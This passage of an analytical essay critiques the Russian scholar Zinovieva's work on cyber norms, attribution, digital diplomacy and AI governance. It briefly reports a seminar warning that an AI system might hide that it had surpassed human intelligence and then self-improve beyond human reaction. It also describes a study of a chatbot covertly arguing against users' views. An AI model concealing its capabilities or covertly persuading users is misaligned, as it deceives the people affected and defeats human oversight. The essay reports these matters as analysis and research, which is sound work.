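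Zinovieva accuses the United States of choosing "convenient norms" and "convenient institutions". In the 2016 article she had used the English term "forum shopping" to describe this method, in which a powerful state supports many overlapping bodies and then uses whichever suits it at the time.

The charge is fair, but Russia does the same. It turned to an open-ended group in 2018, after the expert group deadlocked. And Zinovieva recommended regional regimes in 2016 partly because Russia could control them more effectively.

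The SCO is the main example of such a regime. Its 2009 agreement came into force in 2011, and its members sent the UN a second draft code of conduct in 2015. The textbook notes that its 2023 and 2024 declarations include the same sovereign right over national segments of the internet that Russia invokes, and that its members oppose militarising ICTs. BRICS works more loosely. The textbook presents it as a useful place for developing countries to agree on common positions, which gives those positions legitimacy, but its decisions carry only political weight.

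States can agree on principles in these forums and still distrust each other on practical matters. In 2016 Zinovieva cited the Russian analyst Oleg Demidov, who attributed India's interest in rules of conduct to its fear of cyber threats from China. India now belongs to both organisations alongside China, but a declaration about sovereignty does little to settle disputes over hacking between members.

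She also complains that Western countries have concluded that norms work only among allies, again citing Segal and Goldstein's 2022 report. In her summary, the United States should apply norms among its allies and use deterrence, sanctions and pre-emptive cyber operations against rivals, sharing with them only some limits on military and political use. This is a serious proposal from well-connected people, but it is a think tank's advice, not government policy. In the same year, the United States voted for a Programme of Action meant for all UN members. A Western official could also argue that a norm loses its point if one party can ignore it without consequences, and that sanctions are one way to impose them.

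### Who decides who did it?

Attribution, the naming of whoever is responsible for a cyberattack, can be a political statement or a legal finding based on evidence. Zinovieva argues that Western governments want to make political attribution an accepted norm so that they can act against rivals. Russia insists on legal attribution and rejects sweeping accusations, which it says destroy trust.

Her concern has some basis. Governments often keep their best evidence secret to protect their sources, so other countries have to take the accusation on trust. But no international court or agency routinely investigates cyberattacks, and a state that refuses to cooperate can delay a legal finding indefinitely. Waiting for one would often mean that nobody is held responsible.

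Western governments have done more than issue press statements. In 2020 American prosecutors indicted six named officers of Russian military intelligence over attacks that included NotPetya, the destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. In May 2022 the EU, Britain and the United States attributed to Russia the attack on Viasat's satellite network, which had cut off modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before the invasion. Russia denies such charges. Zinovieva gives Russia's view of the accusations in the article but doesn't discuss either case, so readers don't learn what Russia is accused of.

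The textbook doesn't meet the Russian standard either. It puts the number of especially dangerous attacks on Russia in 2023 at more than 200,000, and infers from how organised they were that foreign intelligence services took part. That may well be right, but it is still political attribution, and it rests on less published evidence than an American indictment does.

### The Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual of 2013, written by experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, examines how the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations. In the 2016 article, Zinovieva reports that Russia officially objects that the manual accepts the militarisation of information space, and holds that states should ban information weapons altogether. She calls the manual a "trial balloon" for making cyberwar legitimate.

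Demidov, whom she quotes fairly, thought the approaches could be compatible. Russia wants to prevent cyber conflicts, while the manual covers what the law requires if one happens. He seems right. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war without endorsing war, and in 2021 a GGE with a Russian member agreed that recalling humanitarian law in no way legitimises conflict.

Later in the same article Zinovieva, much like the manual's experts, examines how existing humanitarian law applies in cyberspace. She argues that it already protects hospitals' computer systems, and she considers how it might cover networks that serve both civilians and armies. Servers have no equivalent of the red cross that a hospital can display, and she reports a proposal by Russian and American specialists to create one for protected systems. The idea is practical, though a marker would also show unscrupulous attackers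 which systems to target.

### The Declaration and the Compact

In April 2022 the Biden administration published the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which commits its supporters to an open, free and secure network. Zinovieva objects that it treats the policies of "so-called authoritarian states" as a threat, and that its roughly sixty supporters make up less than a third of UN members. Her arithmetic is correct, and India, Brazil and South Africa stayed out. The Western reply is that the Declaration describes things governments actually do, such as blocking foreign platforms, and that any state willing to stop doing them may join.

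Sixty states is close to Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but the Declaration lacks the support of the states that matter most to an undivided internet, above all China. Russia's proposed convention does much worse on the same test, because it has far fewer sponsors and no prospect of American support.

She groups the Declaration with other initiatives that she thinks spread Western values, and says that private proposals, such as Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention, usually follow the governments' lead. But Microsoft asked for a binding treaty to stop states from attacking civilians online, which is closer to what Russia says it wants than to anything the United States has supported.

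She also criticized the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN principles on digital cooperation. In the 2022 article, written before the compact had a text, she said it was meant to strengthen the leadership of Western technology giants by replacing rules for states with unenforceable rules for business. In the 2023 report she was more neutral. She listed the compact's likely subjects and left open whether it would be binding.

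The UN adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. It is voluntary, so she was right that nobody can enforce it. But it didn't replace rules for states, which the OEWG kept negotiating separately. The claim about technology giants is only partly convincing. The Compact benefits companies by giving them a say, but it also calls on them to respect human rights and take responsibility for harm on their platforms.

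The 2025 textbook shifts the criticism to the Compact's treatment of sovereignty and its "Western" reading of human rights. It reports that Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact against UN interference in domestic affairs, that six other countries supported Russia and that fifteen abstained. It leaves out the 143 countries that voted not to consider the amendment, on a motion from the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states. The textbook says many countries of the global South accepted the Pact out of solidarity with the Secretary-General and because it wasn't binding. Perhaps some did, but that doesn't explain why an African country led the move against Russia's amendment.

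## Artificial intelligence in diplomacy, security and regulation

Zinovieva came to artificial intelligence through diplomacy. Most of her writing on it is in the 2023 report on digital technology and AI in diplomacy, which has twelve authors. She wrote the introduction and the section on information security, and co-wrote the conclusion and a section on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request). Colleagues wrote the history of digital diplomacy and the section on regulating AI.

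### From social media to data

"Digital diplomacy" at first meant diplomats using social media to reach the public abroad. In the article on cyber diplomacy, Zinovieva traces it to 2006, when the US State Department set up a team to improve the country's image on blogs. Ministries began by opening accounts and commenting on current issues, and later tried to build lasting narratives. She thinks the Russian embassy in London did this well in the late 2010s, with jokes and irony. But fake news made people trust social media less, and diplomats found it harder to get through to them.

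She adds that publicity can make leaders reckless. As an example, she says Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un threatened each other from their Twitter accounts in 2018. Kim had no Twitter account and made his threat in a televised speech, but Trump did answer on Twitter, and her worry about nuclear threats made there is reasonable.

In the introduction to the 2023 report, she describes the next step as "data diplomacy", the use of data analysis and AI in diplomatic work. Ministries that previously only talked to foreigners online can now also measure what they think and adjust their messages accordingly.

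### Bots and non-interference

Natalia Tsvetkova, who wrote the report's chapter on the history of digital diplomacy, divides that history into an American period up to 2012, a Russian one up to 2018 and a Chinese one since. The Russian methods she presents as effective include using bots to push stories into lists of trending topics until newspapers picked them up, and creating pages about a foreign country's domestic disputes. Her example is pages about the problems of Black Americans, with the hashtag #blacklivesmatter, which she says drew emotional reactions from 126 million Americans.

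That number is Facebook's estimate of how many people may have seen any post on any subject from the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts. It doesn't measure reactions. Moscow has denied interfering in American politics, yet a report from the foreign ministry's university lists the operation among the successes of Russian digital diplomacy.

Her other evidence of success is also weak. She writes that the broadcaster RT had more than 400 million YouTube subscribers in 2017, when no channel had even 100 million. To show that Russia is a leading digital power, she cites an Oxford inventory of organised social media manipulation. She also claims that Russian posts improved Turkish attitudes to Russia, but one of her sources is an article whose web address includes the words "Russia's role seen negative". In a 2023 paper in Nature Communications, Gregory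 Eady and colleagues compared survey answers with Twitter records from the 2016 election and found no meaningful link between seeing the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting.

The Russian pages posing as Black American activists, whether or not they worked, are hard to reconcile with the rule against interfering in other states' internal affairs, which Zinovieva lists among the UN norms in the same report. Tsvetkova criticises Washington for using social media to encourage opposition movements during the Arab Spring. If that was interference, so were the Russian pages. She also mentions, correctly, that the Pentagon ran fake Facebook profiles, but this only means that both governments broke the rule. Zinovieva didn't write this chapter, but as editor she included it alongside her own without comment.

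### Negotiating in public

In *International Negotiations in the Digital Age*, Lebedeva and Zinovieva (2023) argue that digital technology changes the tools and tactics of negotiation but not its three stages, which are preparation, the talks themselves, and carrying out the result. Marina Lebedeva, Zinovieva's colleague at MGIMO, contributed the theory of negotiation, and Zinovieva contributed the material on technology.

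The biggest change in how negotiators prepare for talks is that they can study public opinion as it shifts. Before the Brexit talks, the British side tracked Twitter hashtags to see which terms people might accept. The method is cheap and fast, but Twitter users are not a representative sample of voters. Lebedeva and Zinovieva also credit favourable opinion on social media with helping to bring about the Iran nuclear deal. Even if it did help, it did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018.

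They are more convincing on the drawbacks. A single database shared by several ministries gives negotiators the whole picture, but anyone who breaks into it can steal everything at once. Companies or the other side can use bots and fakes to pressure the people preparing a position. During the talks, the public becomes something like a third party, and negotiators start addressing it instead of each other.

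Video calls save money and let hostile delegations avoid awkward handshakes. They also prevent disputes about where to meet, such as the long one over Berlin in 1954, when the Soviet Union and the Western powers argued over whose building would host each session. But they lack coffee breaks, when a diplomat can suggest an idea hypothetically and drop it if the other side seems to dislike it. Lebedeva and Zinovieva cite the Russian-Ukrainian talks of early 2022, which moved to video after three rounds in person. By the end of March the delegations were meeting in person again, in Istanbul.

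### What AI can do for a diplomat

Zinovieva wrote the section on generative AI with Anna Sytnik and Tatyana Isaeva. Much of it concerns routine work. They report that the Russian foreign ministry already used AI to screen visa applications and answer citizens' questions, and that an IBM program helped trade negotiators identify a product's country of origin, which determines the tariff. They expected generative AI to summarise long documents, assemble briefing files, draft press releases and model how a negotiation might go.

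They sensibly warn that a model may invent facts when it lacks information, and may leak what users or developers put into it. It may also write grammatically perfect text that is still unacceptable, because diplomatic language depends on protocol and on the state of relations between two countries. They conclude that an expert must check everything the model produces, and they want developers to train models for diplomats on data they control. This would help with accuracy and tone, but it wouldn't protect a secret draft that a diplomat pastes into a foreign company's chatbot.

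Practice has since developed roughly as they expected. Shtrykova and Fyodorov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Factor in the Transformation of International Relations*, report that several countries use AI to plan foreign policy, model crises and prepare for negotiations. Denisov (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Diplomatic Strategy*, describes Chinese work on using algorithms to forecast conflicts, which the leadership treats as part of modernising the state.

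Zinovieva returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Social and Humanitarian Education Facing the Challenges of Artificial Sociality*, a guide for university teachers that she and Baykov edited and wrote with eight others (Baykov and Zinovieva, 2026). One chapter explains how to spot careless use of AI in students' work, including invented sources and statistics, so the earlier warning about made-up facts still applies. The guide also covers building AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, whereas the 2023 section was mostly about chatbots. Another section, unsigned like the rest, deals with digital sovereignty and political bias in AI.

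One of the two predictions at the end of the 2023 section is that AI is unlikely to replace diplomats, because technology only mediates between people and mistakes in diplomacy are too serious. The argument about mistakes gets weaker as models improve. A better reason is that negotiators make commitments on behalf of governments, and governments will probably want a person they can instruct and hold responsible.

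They also predict that the first states to adopt AI in diplomacy will gain an advantage, but they give no evidence for this. Access to good models may matter more than adopting AI early. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, so a Russian diplomat who adopts AI early will probably use a weaker model.

### How well AI persuades

In the report, Tsvetkova expects countries to compete over whose AI model the world uses, because the winner could build its own political line into the answers. She also thinks AI can gradually shape users' preferences. Sytnik, Anna Abramova and Alexandra Ulanova, who wrote the section on regulation, warn that generative AI can produce convincing false text and video on any scale.

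In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to Tsvetkova's scenario in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, but after eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

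A slant hidden in everyday answers therefore looks less dangerous than Tsvetkova supposed, at least over two months and on one economic question. A model that a whole country used for years might have a larger effect. Open persuasion looks more dangerous, but a foreign government would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The Russian pages only had to put a post in front of people, which is easier.

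### The nuclear comparison and strategic stability

Zinovieva opens the report by claiming that digital technology and the internet now play the role nuclear technology played in the 20th century, as a strategic tool that matters for military leadership, economic growth and prestige. She takes the comparison from a 2021 report by the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, and adds that AI is especially important.

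The comparison with nuclear weapons is fair as a statement about prestige and rivalry, but it is a poor guide to how states could control AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, and a few of them could keep the materials scarce, whereas most AI is built by companies that sell it to anyone who pays or even give it away.

Lebedeva disagrees with Zinovieva, her former co-author, about multipolarity. In *Global politics in the context of digitalization*, an interview that Alekseeva and Lebedeva (2026) gave to a Russian journal, she agrees that digital technology will change the world's political order, as the industrial revolution did and, to a lesser degree, nuclear energy. But she rejects the usual idea that a multipolar world consists of several leading states, and counts companies and international organisations among the centres of power. Zinovieva writes in her introduction that digital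 technology is strengthening multipolarity, thanks to China's progress and Russia's position as a "global cyber power". The interview's abstract names only the United States and China as the new leaders.

Zinovieva also writes that AI has become a factor in strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first. She warns that a digital conflict between great powers could turn into a real war, but doesn't explain what AI adds to this danger. It could, for example, help an attacker find hidden missiles or leave leaders less time to decide whether a warning is genuine. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of US Foreign Policy* (Tsvetkova, 2025) comes closer to the problem, including the risks of automated nuclear decisions among the four uses of AI research it reviews.

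The 2023 report does not discuss the possibility of developers losing control of an AI system. In the report, "control" usually means a government's control over companies or information. No chapter heading in the 2026 guide refers to loss of control by developers either.

People around Zinovieva have discussed the risk of humans losing control of AI. PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) covers a seminar that this Russian security think tank ran with MGIMO in December 2025. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the think tank's advisory board, warned there that an AI system might hide that it had surpassed human intelligence and then improve itself faster than people could react. Dresvyanin, a doctoral student whom Zinovieva supervises, calls AI a challenge to human control over history in *From Big Data to Big Power* (2025), but he is writing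 about the uncontrolled distribution of power through technology.

Zinovieva classifies security threats by whether the person behind them is a soldier, a terrorist or a criminal. An AI system acting against its developers' wishes would be hard to classify this way, because there might be no person behind the threat.

### "AI colonialism" and the values of models

Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova argue that AI is creating a new kind of colonialism. Good models need a lot of data and computing power, and rich countries and large companies own most of both. A company with many users collects more data from them, improves its product and attracts still more users. Companies in rich countries also pay people in poorer ones low wages to label the data. The three writers note that Russia's proposed UN convention on information security mentions the danger of such unequal relations.

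The inequality is real, but the same mechanism also helps Russian companies. The paper describes Yandex's ability to gather so much data in Russian as an advantage, but a user in Kazakhstan might ask who benefits. Since 2025, Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have also released strong models that anyone may download and retrain. These models make poorer countries less dependent on foreign services, though those countries still need computers to run them.

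Their second argument is that AI will divide the internet further because a model reflects the worldview of the country or region that makes it. They infer this from how developers use human feedback. After a model has learned from a mass of text, people usually compare its answers, and developers adjust it to produce more of what those people prefer. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova expect the Chinese chatbot Ernie and the American ChatGPT to explain the trade war between their countries differently.

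The paper is probably right about the trade war, but its two arguments are hard to reconcile. If workers in poor countries do much of the labelling, the values can't simply come from the people giving the feedback. They come largely from the company's instructions to those people, and sometimes from the law. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI required content to reflect "core socialist values". The paper describes the draft at some length, including its provisions on privacy, copyright and discrimination, but omits this requirement.

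### Who should oversee AI?

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported calls for a new UN body on AI. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova report that Russia considers it unacceptable to create supranational bodies to supervise AI. Russia wanted the security questions to go to the OEWG, the UN working group it had helped create. They worry that new bodies would duplicate work, and say that the United States prefers to agree on norms in closed groups such as the G7 and then spread them to everyone else.

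In the conclusion, which is harsher, Zinovieva and Roman Reinhardt accuse the United States and its allies of seeking an "imperial order" in which a few states write the rules for AI. They say Russia defends the equality of sovereign states. The charge fits the G7, but it fits the British AI safety summit of November 2023 less well because China, India and Brazil signed its declaration. Tsvetkova nevertheless treats the summit as part of an American alliance. In March 2024 the United States also took a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it without a vote.

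Abramova has since served on the UN advisory body on AI that Guterres set up in October 2023. MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that she attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where Guterres met members of the body. The body's final report had recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but had not proposed an agency with enforcement powers.

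The General Assembly created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It is a forum for governments and others and has no power to inspect or bind anyone, so Russia can take part without giving up its objection to supranational oversight. Both mandates exclude military uses.

By then the United States had become a more vocal opponent than Russia. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts at centralised global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's forty members, while Russia voted in favour. The two governments still agree on the main point, that no international body should supervise their AI, though Zinovieva could take the American position as proof that the United States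 doesn't want universal rules.

Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova wanted the SCO and BRICS to develop a system of AI governance too. So far these groups have mainly agreed on principles. In a July 2025 statement, BRICS leaders gave the UN the central role and stressed national sovereignty. In September 2025 the SCO affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, but this right is of limited use to members without chips or engineers. A Tajik ministry that adopts a Chinese model, for example, may come to depend on China in the way the argument about AI colonialism describes.

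### Autonomous weapons

Because military uses are excluded, governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, in separate UN talks in Geneva. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed there to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the governments hadn't decided whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

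Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, but that existing law and voluntary norms are not enough for information security, which needs a global treaty. Writing about American policy in 2016, Zinovieva argued that a state with an advantage in a technology avoids rules that would limit it. This seems a more likely reason for Russia's differing positions than the legal argument that the laws of war were written for weapons, including autonomous ones, and apply less clearly to attacks on computer networks. Russia uses drones on a huge scale in Ukraine and has reason to avoid new restrictions.

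In her section of the 2023 report, Zinovieva writes that regulating lethal autonomous systems is becoming an important international issue and that Russia's aim is the peaceful development of the ICT environment. She doesn't mention Russia's position on these weapons. In November 2023, 164 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for urgent attention to them, and Russia was one of five that voted against it.
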